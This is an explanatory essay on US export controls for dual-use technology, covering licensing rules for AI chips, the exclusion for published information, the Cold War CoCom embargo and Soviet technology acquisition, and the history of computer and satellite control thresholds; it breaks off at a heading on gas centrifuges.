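# Export controls on dual-use technology: how well they work, and how publication and civil disobedience weaken them

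## What an export control does and what it leaves out

An export control is a law that requires anyone sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad to first get an export licence from the government. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A fast chip can sort medical scans or simulate a warhead, and an encryption program can protect a bank's payments or an army's orders. Banning all trade in such technology would severely damage ordinary commerce, so officials try to distinguish between buyers and refuse only some of them.

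In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the ban (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Modern American controls date from 1940. In 1949 Congress created a comprehensive peacetime system, which was soon used mainly against the Soviet bloc. The present statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no expiry date.

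A buyer denied a controlled product usually has alternatives. It may buy something comparable from a foreign maker, smuggle or steal the original, develop its own, or use a published version. A control achieves more when these alternatives are slow, expensive and inferior, but the law itself allows some of them.

### One chip through the system

An American company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip abroad has to follow the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for dual-use items, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. BIS's *Part 734* applies these rules to nearly every item inside the United States, items of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends first on its classification on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has its own number. An item that matches no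 entry is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

The fastest AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and the exporter next checks the destination. These chips need a licence for any country under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they have also needed one since 19 November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying American company.

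An export can require a licence because of who the buyer is, not only where the goods are delivered. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the licence requirement applies to any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever it operates, so a sale to a Chinese firm still needs a licence if delivery is in Germany. BIS also keeps an Entity List of parties whose activities the government reasonably believes threaten US security or foreign policy, and the exporter has to check the customer against it.

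If the sale needs a licence, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the application alongside BIS. They have 30 days to respond, and disagreements go to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the think tank CSIS. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists about 30,500 applications for 2025, with an average wait of 62 days. The exporters CSIS surveyed had waited far longer than the 38 days BIS reported for fiscal 2023, although the sample leaned towards semiconductor companies.

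The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the information relevant to the review. Officials in those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them (*Export Controls*, 2025). BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

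Such conditions can account for much of a control's effect. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's gazette of rules, capped total shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume of the same product shipped for use in the United States. It also required the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users and an independent laboratory to examine every shipment before it left.

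The chip stays under American jurisdiction after delivery. Sending it on to another foreign country is a re-export, and handing it to a new user in the same country is an in-country transfer. Either may need new permission. BIS officials sometimes visit to check that the goods are where they should be. They completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all after shipment.

An exporter who breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS's *Penalties* lists the administrative maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also bar an offender from exporting. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* reports that the fixed sum did not rise in 2026. For expensive equipment, the limit based on transaction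 value matters far more. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, agreed to pay $252 million, the statutory maximum, for sales to a party on the Entity List.

### Two lists with different rules

The State Department licenses weapons and other items on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which differ from the EAR in several ways that can decide a case. Courts may not review the decision to put an item on the list. The arms statute also does not require officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether suppliers outside the control offer a comparable product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, an American who performs a defence service for a foreign person has made an export, even if both are in the United States and no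 object changes hands. The fixed maximum civil penalty is $1,271,078, higher than under the EAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025).

Moving a product between the lists can therefore change what a company may sell, even though the product stays the same. This happened to firearms makers in March 2020, when responsibility for certain guns and ammunition passed from the State Department to the Commerce Department. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) notes that American officials have argued repeatedly over which department should handle commercial satellites.

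The list an item is on does not fully determine how it is controlled. When President Clinton transferred commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, many of the munitions-style terms still applied. Officials still did not have to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and the Justice Department gained a vote on policy.

### Controls without a border crossing

Some exports happen inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign colleague in California, the EAR treat this as an export to that colleague's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Release can mean letting someone inspect an item closely enough to learn the technology, or talking about it. The EAR count only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas ITAR counts every citizenship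 the person holds or has held (Boston College, *Key Definitions*)._Disclosure_ to an engineer who was born Iranian and is now only Canadian is therefore an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under ITAR.

American jurisdiction also extends to goods that have never been in the United States. A foreign-made product can fall under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted destinations. Under the foreign direct product rule, even a chip with no American parts can be covered if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Most versions of the rule apply only to particular products going to particular countries or buyers. The rule is powerful because foreign factories depend on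 American tools, and it would weaken if they found others.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item. It can require a licence for a sale that list and destination controls would otherwise allow, for example if the exporter knows the goods will go into a missile programme. Its weakness is that it relies on what the exporter knows, and a buyer planning a prohibited use will try to hide it.

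BIS can also tell a single company, by private letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is-informed" letter is quick because it takes effect without the public notice of an ordinary rule, but outsiders may not learn that it exists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to order the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the order's legal basis.

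### Allies with their own lists

A US refusal to license an export achieves little if a firm in another country fills the order. In 1949 the United States and its main European allies set up CoCom, an informal committee that coordinated their embargo lists against the communist bloc until 1994. In 1951 Congress made American foreign aid conditional on compliance with American controls.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, keeps common lists of arms and dual-use items but leaves every licensing decision to its members and cannot compel them. In December 1998, for example, the members agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but each was to do so in light of its own export control regime. Two governments could therefore follow the agreement and still reach opposite decisions about the same product.

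Gaps also open when allies control the same equipment at different times. Japan put one class of advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon, on its control list in July 2023, but the Netherlands didn't list it until September 2024. To cover such gaps, American law brings a machine of this kind under the EAR if it contains any amount of controlled American content and is going to a plant for advanced chips, unless the country that first exported it already lists it. BIS concedes that American and allied controls still differ in some areas, especially chipmaking equipment and components.

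### The exclusion for published information

The largest deliberate exclusion is for knowledge that is already public. Section 734.7 of the EAR treats unclassified technology or software as "published", and therefore outside the regulations, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include open libraries, unrestricted subscriptions, conferences that the interested public can attend, and websites open to all. A manuscript submitted to a journal's editors and reviewers also qualifies if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

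Section 734.8 also excludes from the EAR the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must be free to publish. A sponsor may review a paper to protect a patent or remove its own confidential data, but once the researchers decide to keep a result proprietary, it is subject to the EAR again. The exclusion covers only the results of the research and does not give anyone the right to receive controlled technology to carry it out.

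Suppose an American engineer writes an algorithm for designing a controlled type of chip. While the file is on a company server, emailing it to a colleague in Shanghai may need a licence, and so may showing it to a Chinese colleague in the next office. If the company posts the file on an open website, anyone in Shanghai may download it and no one needs a licence. The algorithm is equally useful to a weapons laboratory either way. An edition of the official questions and answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, treats a doctoral thesis as publicly available if it is in a university library's open stacks. If the thesis is not readily available there, its author may need a licence to send a copy overseas, unless the work was fundamental research.

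The exclusion depends on public availability, so publishing removes the control. BIS has made two exceptions. Files that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver stay under the EAR even when someone posts them online. Published encryption software also stays under the EAR, unless its source code is publicly available and meets further conditions. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, although the same code on a disk is initially subject to them.

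### Goods, information and services

Export control is best suited to physical goods. A chip has to be made in a factory and shipped, so inspectors can detain or seize it. BIS counted 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025. Gallagher and colleagues judge control most feasible where hardware depends on a critical material or component that has few sources.

Information is different because the sender keeps the original and every recipient can make more copies. Gallagher and colleagues expect that attempts to deny access will fail for technology that is almost entirely software. But a copy's usefulness depends on what else the recipient needs to use it. The drawings of a lithography machine are of little use without skilled engineers and a supply of precise parts, while an encryption program works as soon as someone runs it. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a working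 AI model, lie between the two, since anyone can copy them but running a large model takes powerful chips. They got their own control-list entry, 4E091, in January 2025, but BIS announced within months that it would not enforce the rule that created it, and removed the entry in November 2026.

Someone who rents computing power, or sends questions to a model hosted on its developer's machines, receives only results. The provider can cut off access at any time, so a remote service is easier to withdraw than a file. Remote services also fit awkwardly into a law about exporting items, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

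BIS's rule of November 2026 restricts rented computing power by controlling exports of the chips that supply it. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipment. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed weighted by the length of the numbers the chip handles, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that operate as a linked whole are counted together. The control does not apply when a Chinese company rents less than the threshold from a foreign data centre that has no other customers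 headquartered in arms-embargoed countries.

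## How much delay the Cold War embargo bought

Whether a control works depends on its aim. The most ambitious aim is denial, which means the target never gets the technology. A more modest one is delay, which keeps the controlling country some years ahead. A control may also be worth having if it only raises the target's costs, for example by forcing it to pay smugglers or build its own factory. But controls also lose the controlling country sales and cause quarrels with its allies. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1958 definition, which Merton (2025) quotes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, export controls should weaken the other country's military enough to "warrant any costs", including any loss of military strength at home.

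Judging whether a control achieved each aim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the control. A country that lacks a machine may never have wanted it, or may have been unable to run it. A ten-year lag shows that a control worked only if the lag would otherwise have been shorter. Even without the control, the target would have spent something on spying and research, and foreign rivals would have taken some of the sales the exporter lost.

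### A simple model of delay

Suppose a country wants a technology that others refuse to sell it. It has several substitute routes, such as smuggling, theft and its own development, and each succeeds at some yearly rate: r1, r2 and so on. A route with a rate of 0.5 takes two years on average. If the routes succeed independently and one success is enough, the rates add up:

expected wait in years = 1 / (r1 + r2 + ...)

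The rates add because, on any one day, the chance that at least one route succeeds is almost exactly the sum of the routes' separate chances. The formula fits any technology with several sources, though Commey (2026) applies it to AI models in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

Suppose smuggling has a rate of 0.5 per year, theft 0.2 and domestic development 0.3. The total is 1, so the expected wait is one year. If customs officers stop all smuggling, the total falls to 0.5 and the expected wait rises to two years. Stopping the theft instead would add only three months. These are averages, and the actual wait depends heavily on luck. With smuggling stopped, the country has about a 37 per cent chance of still waiting after two years, compared with 14 per cent when all three routes are open.

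Suppose someone publishes the design for free. If downloading it takes a day, the expected wait for the information drops to about a day, however well customs officers do their work. If the country also needs a precision machine, it has to wait for both, so publication saves time only if the design would otherwise have arrived after the machine.

The formula assumes that each rate stays constant, so a smuggler's tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. It also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that no event, such as a war or a police crackdown, affects several routes at once. In Commey's model, the target chooses how hard to try, and it tries harder the more it values the technology. It may also put more effort into the routes left open. If the country in the example responded to the loss of smuggling by doubling its other two rates, to 0.4 and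 0.6, the expected wait would return to one year, and the control would have cost the target money without delaying it.

### What passed through CoCom

CoCom, the committee that coordinated the Western embargo, met in Paris and had seventeen members by 1989. Its lists included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Any member could veto an export to the bloc, because approval had to be unanimous (Marks 2023, *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*). But only the United States controlled re-exports (Galeev and Sastry, *The Cold War History of Export Controls*), so goods were much easier to divert once they had reached a first foreign buyer.

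The early embargo covered many goods, and the bloc adjusted to it. By the mid-1950s the CIA was reporting that controls had some "retarding effect" on the bloc's economies, but that the bloc's own supply of many listed goods had "improved markedly" (Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*). Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s because its members had settled on a narrow list of militarily significant goods. During the détente of the 1970s, members requested thousands of exceptions each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. In 1978 the Commerce Department refused fewer than 5 per cent of applications to export to the Soviet Union (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023, *U.S. sensitive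 technology export controls toward China*).

Soviet intelligence also collected technology the West would not sell. The KGB set up Directorate T for this in 1963, and by the 1980s the directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. A former engineer in the directorate gave the West a set of documents, code-named Farewell, and the US Defense Department used them to estimate how far this collection had narrowed the American lead. The fullest public account is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which describes two Soviet programmes.

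In one Soviet programme, weapons designers in twelve industries requested specific Western documents and sample machines. A Military Industrial Commission approved the requests, budgeted for them and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors filled about a third of them, wholly or in part.

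The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a strong sign that Western security measures, including export controls, were having an effect. The figure is better evidence of delay than of outright denial, because unfilled requests stayed on the list. If every open request had the same one-in-three chance of being filled each year, the average request would take about three years to fill. The number of requests was growing by about 15 per cent a year, which suggests the designers expected results.

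Export controls did not apply to most of the documents that Soviet collectors acquired. They obtained about 100,000 a year. Some 90 per cent were unclassified, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those were under any corporate or government restriction, which left roughly three-quarters of the total open to anyone. Documents from NASA and its contractors were the main unclassified source on aerospace, and helped Soviet engineers design a space shuttle very similar to the American one. But restricted items were more valuable on average, since about 76 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials rated most significant were probably under some Western control.

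The other programme bought production machinery in bulk, often through private traders who falsified licences and set up dummy companies. American officials identified more than 300 participating firms in over 30 countries. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one time had more than 75 firms. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large American VAX computers through South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, Soviet buyers obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, some of which was not controlled at the time. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credited this equipment with cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

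The CIA gave a similar account in 1982, reporting that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Its deputy director, John McMahon, said that intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

Years saved don't fully measure how much the Soviets benefited. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved their radar designers about five years. Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the basic time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon had stayed about the same. The gain appeared mostly in the quality of the weapons.

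### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In the most notorious breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines in the early 1980s, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. As Galeev and Sastry recount, the Norwegian trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while the Japanese trade ministry recorded the machines as older models outside CoCom's lists. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, and NATO found the submarines much harder to track.

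American investigators uncovered the $17 million sale in 1987, and Congress barred both suppliers from exporting to the United States for three years. Marks cites an estimate that new equipment for tracking the submarines could have cost the Defense Department as much as $8 billion. A higher estimate of $30 billion rests mainly on the claim, which Merton calls hyperbolic, that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

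Both figures depend on the assumption that the Soviet Union could not have made quiet propellers without this sale. But Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down before, and changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of the rules. French officials defended their own sale by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. If Toshiba had refused again, the shipyard might have made quiet propellers with French machines. The episode also violates the model's assumption that routes are independent, since one supplier's breach led another to follow.

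### Why bought technology often went unused

A country can own a machine for years before it gets much use from it. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and a 1975 survey found that many stood idle years later. According to Merton, 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand with tracing paper.

The planning system explains much of this. A factory manager had to meet a quota and risked missing it if he stopped production to install unfamiliar equipment. Lind and Mastanduno report that Soviet managers at one chemical plant made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands, three turns and the direction. Organisations also competed for imports. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

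Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept most of its part number. But by the time they had equipped a plant to make a Western product, Western firms had usually moved on to a newer one. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to become even slower as chips grew to hundreds of thousands of connections.

Levin and colleagues conclude that internal failings of this kind, more than the embargo, kept the Soviet Union behind. They write that even the studies that set out to measure the role of export controls found no substantial evidence of a significant effect. They add that the technology gap persisted after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and after it tightened them a decade later.

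That argument is stronger for the civilian economy than for weapons. Idle photocopiers in design offices are weak evidence about missile factories, which got money, equipment and scientists first. By the early 1980s more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western documents and hardware, and the Defense Department thought the Soviet Union was far better at absorbing them than the department had previously believed. The embargo mattered more where the Soviet Union could have made good use of the machines it was denied.

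### Lind and Mastanduno's three lessons

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this record and also apply them to present controls on China. One is that a control list tends to grow, even when officials intend to keep it short. CoCom's members wanted to restrict military technology and leave other trade alone, but a strong civilian industry also supports an army. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Defense Department, argued that the United States should worry less about finished products and more about the know-how to design and manufacture them. The department then drew up a list covering fifteen broad areas, including software and computer networking. The report even favoured controlling commercial computers, because their wide use would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

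Foreign policy and domestic politics also led to more controls. Presidents Carter and Reagan used export restrictions to punish the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the repression in Poland. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in trucks from a plant with Western equipment, members of Congress asked why anyone had allowed the sale of that equipment. Officials learned that it was safer to restrict too much. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* observed, anyone could buy "at a thousand different places". A longer list of controlled goods takes more work to enforce and gives foreign firms and governments more reasons to ignore it.

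CoCom did not keep key technologies out of Soviet hands. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls complicated Soviet purchases and probably contributed to the Western lead, but they give more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to spread and develop what it acquired.

CoCom's members quarrelled even though they had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Most of them faced the Soviet army across a border or a sea, and at most 10 per cent of their trade was with the Warsaw Pact. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies, many of which had contracts for a Soviet pipeline project. European governments told the companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts. The sanctions damaged the United States' alliances and had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

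Even so, neither scholar rejects export controls. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno called them worth the effort if the list of controlled items stays short, though he expected "a modest contribution" at best. Lind added that a delay is useful only if the country that gains the time uses it to innovate.

### The case that the embargo worked

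Galeev and Sastry, who focus on computing, write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". CoCom was already in place when transistors began to transform telecommunications in the 1950s, and they argue that it reinforced America's early lead. Soviet engineers had few chances to learn from American ones, and Soviet computers rarely sold even in other countries of the bloc. But they also blame the chaotic distribution of imported machines, and elsewhere in the essay they acknowledge that CoCom's results may have been mixed.

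Marks goes further, claiming that export controls played a critical role in the outcome of the Cold War. As evidence, he notes that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society resembling early-1950s America. Central planning would explain that at least as well. Marks also stresses that Stalin and his successors chose to trade little with the West, which made the embargo easier to enforce. This choice also means that the Soviet Union would have bought less Western technology than other countries even without an embargo.

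A better argument starts from CoCom's failures. If diverted machinery cut the Western lead in microelectronics by about six years, that machinery was valuable. Soviet factories could presumably have closed more of the gap if they had been free to order whatever they wanted, with training, spare parts and maintenance. Soviet diplomats also lobbied hard against the controls, which Merton considers perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that the controls hurt the Soviet Union. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno regard as authoritative, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

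It is hard to be more definite than Hanson because the records mostly cover technology that reached the Soviet Union. Nobody could list the machines that Soviet planners never requested because they expected a refusal, or the weapons they would have built with them. Many of the figures also come from officials who wanted tighter controls, or from Soviet managers who tended to exaggerate their savings. A 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much. A CIA document called the resulting loss of Western security "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable".

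Even the size of the gap was uncertain. In 1985 the Defense Department put the Western lead in microelectronics at four to six years. A year later the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but both may come from the CIA, because Robert Gates, then head of its analysts, hinted in a covering letter that the agency had written the earlier paper (Gates, in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). The 1986 report called export controls only "possibly" a cause of the lag and put more blame on Soviet production and management. According to Merton, the agency was generally pessimistic about the embargo, because allies often failed to join American controls and the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc.

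Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, came closest to estimating the delay. In 1978 he judged that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, but he did not separate out how much of that lead the controls had caused.

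## How progress and foreign makers overtook controls on computers and satellites

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly every computer to communist countries. By then factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped trying to license the first generation of them, including IBM's PC-XT. It kept its controls on the most powerful machines, so officials had to decide how powerful a computer could be before it needed special permission.

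*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes the early attempts. In 1988 the department proposed a line at 160 million arithmetic operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1 supercomputer. That number was fixed, but ordinary computers got faster every year, and by 1995 a workstation with one processor could match or beat a single-processor Cray of the late 1980s. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete.

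### Seven increases in eight years

In 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure of computer speed, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which adjusts for the length of the numbers a computer's processors handle. A licensing officer can calculate it from the hardware's specifications alone, without running a program on the computer. American controls on AI chips now use a similar measure, total processing performance.

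The table shows how the threshold rose, with dates and figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). For 1996 onward, it gives the limit for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date of change | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
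| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about every ten months on average. It would have risen faster at first, but when the United States proposed 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, accepted only 1,500.

Military buyers in the same countries faced a lower limit until 2000, and from 1996 exporters had to work out whether a buyer was military. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports that computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Over the same period, sellers illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

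### How a computer becomes uncontrollable

Goodman and colleagues call a computer uncontrollable when governments and manufacturers can no longer keep track of it at a tolerable cost. A manufacturer can follow a dozen room-sized machines that its own engineers install. It loses track of a model once dealers have sold hundreds or thousands of units, and once the first owners start reselling theirs. Buyers could also expand some models themselves. A small version of Silicon Graphics' Challenge computer cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less and fell below the threshold, but its owner could add processors later without telling the manufacturer. They assumed that computers of this type became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped.

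Suppose the fastest uncontrollable computer has speed P, and that this speed doubles every d years. A threshold T then lasts for:

years until overtaken = d × log2(T / P)

The study estimated P at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and projected that it would reach 7,600 in 1997, doubling about every 2.3 years. At that rate, P would reach a threshold set at twice its current level in about 2.3 years, and one set at ten times that level in less than eight. The threshold in force in 1995 was 1,500 MTOPS, which ordinary computers had already exceeded.

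### The Stanford test

Goodman and colleagues, who wrote the study at Stanford University for the Commerce and Defense Departments, argued that a computer threshold makes sense only if some important military work needs a powerful computer, a country of concern has the skill to do that work, and the computers have features that let officials control them.

The study turned these conditions into a range for the control threshold. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that countries of concern can get anyway, either by buying a model that cannot be controlled or by building their own. A threshold below this would cover sales that officials cannot stop. The upper bound is the speed at which the next important military uses begin. A threshold above this would let adversaries buy computers that they need and could not otherwise get.

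In 1995 the range was about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. One cluster of military uses began at about 7,000, including developing acoustic sensors and processing certain radar images. Another began at about 10,000, including military weather forecasting and some simulations of nuclear blasts. A threshold just below 7,000 would therefore have covered both.

The study forecast that by 1997 the lower bound would be 7,600 and the range would have closed. Officials could keep the threshold at 7,000 and burden American companies for little benefit, or raise it and stop protecting the first cluster. Raising it to just under 10,000 would protect the second cluster for a while, but the study expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The upper bound can also fall, because better algorithms let a slower computer do the same job.

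Faster computers make new military uses possible at the top of the range, so the controls did not lose all their value at once. But the two traditional reasons for them, nuclear weapons and codebreaking, had already weakened. A country could design a basic nuclear weapon with computers far below the lower bound, though faster ones might still help it design a more advanced weapon. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, even the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, was designed on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

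Goodman's group repeated the exercise three years later in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998). They concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", and found it increasingly hard to name a military use that met all three conditions.

The lower bound is less exact than it looks. In 1998, GAO criticized the first Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and for not calculating the cost of tracking them. The study also did not assess which countries could use the computers for military purposes, although the government had requested this. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not collect the data he would have needed.

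### Linked computers

A buyer who cannot get one fast computer can link many slow ones. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that people had used readily available parts to build clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. The licensing threshold at the time was 28,000 and applied to each computer separately, so a country could import every part of a cluster without a licence.

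Indian engineers had done something similar years earlier. India's weather bureau received a Cray in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by such conditions and by the price of foreign supercomputers, the engineers built their own from commercial processors. Their Param 8600, introduced in 1992, linked 64 processors and had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second.

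But a cluster can do less than its rating suggests. Ordinary networks passed data between computers 10 to 100 times less effectively than the connections inside a supercomputer. That matters little if each computer can work on its own part of the problem, as in some kinds of image analysis. Clusters did badly at weather prediction, where the parts constantly affect one another. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was also harder to run than to build. Still, Goodman and colleagues judged that clusters could at least adequately handle about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined.

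### Whose computers overtook the threshold

Foreign manufacturers contributed little to the spread of these computers. GAO found in 1998 that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. Its analysis suggested that countries such as China and Russia could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Yet the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, announced the same year that computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available, as the Stanford group had predicted. Both findings can be true, because many of the widely available computers were American, and raising the threshold made them more widely available still.

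By 2002 the threshold had moved ahead of the market. The government justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers of about that speed. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) reports that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server that May. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs, although that figure does not show how important the other 2 per cent were.

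### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" market

Foreign makers mattered much more in satellites. During the 1990s, responsibility for commercial communications satellites passed from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, were then accused of passing technology to China while using Chinese rockets to launch their satellites, and the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate. Congress put the satellites and their parts back on the Munitions List, effective March 1999.

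The change also affected foreign manufacturers, because ITAR lacks the EAR's allowance for a modest share of American parts. A single listed component could give the State Department a say over where a European company sold its satellite. The Franco-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by offering an "ITAR-free" model without such parts. A Chinese rocket launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. American companies lost the component sales, and China still got a modern satellite. Foreign encryption products put similar pressure on American software controls in the 1990s.

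According to industry figures, the American share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from roughly three-fifths in the late 1990s to two-fifths by the mid-2000s. Companies blamed ITAR, but demand for commercial satellites also slumped after the telecommunications bust of 2000–2001, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger competitors. Customers ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites each year, so a handful of contracts could change the American share sharply. That share was back above half by 2013, before the rules changed again, although these figures include government satellites, which export controls barely affect.

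The ITAR-free model is better evidence that American companies lost business because of the controls, since its main selling point was avoiding them, but it does not show how many buyers would otherwise have chosen an American satellite. The controls probably caused part of the decline, but the market-share figures cannot show how much.

Congress allowed a partial reversal in 2013. From November 2014 most commercial communications satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's list, while the more sensitive military ones stayed on the Munitions List. The ban on exports to China, including exports for launch there, remained. So did the rule that any amount of controlled American satellite content brings a foreign satellite bound for China under American jurisdiction. A manufacturer that wanted Chinese business therefore still had a reason to avoid American parts.

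### Gas centrifuges

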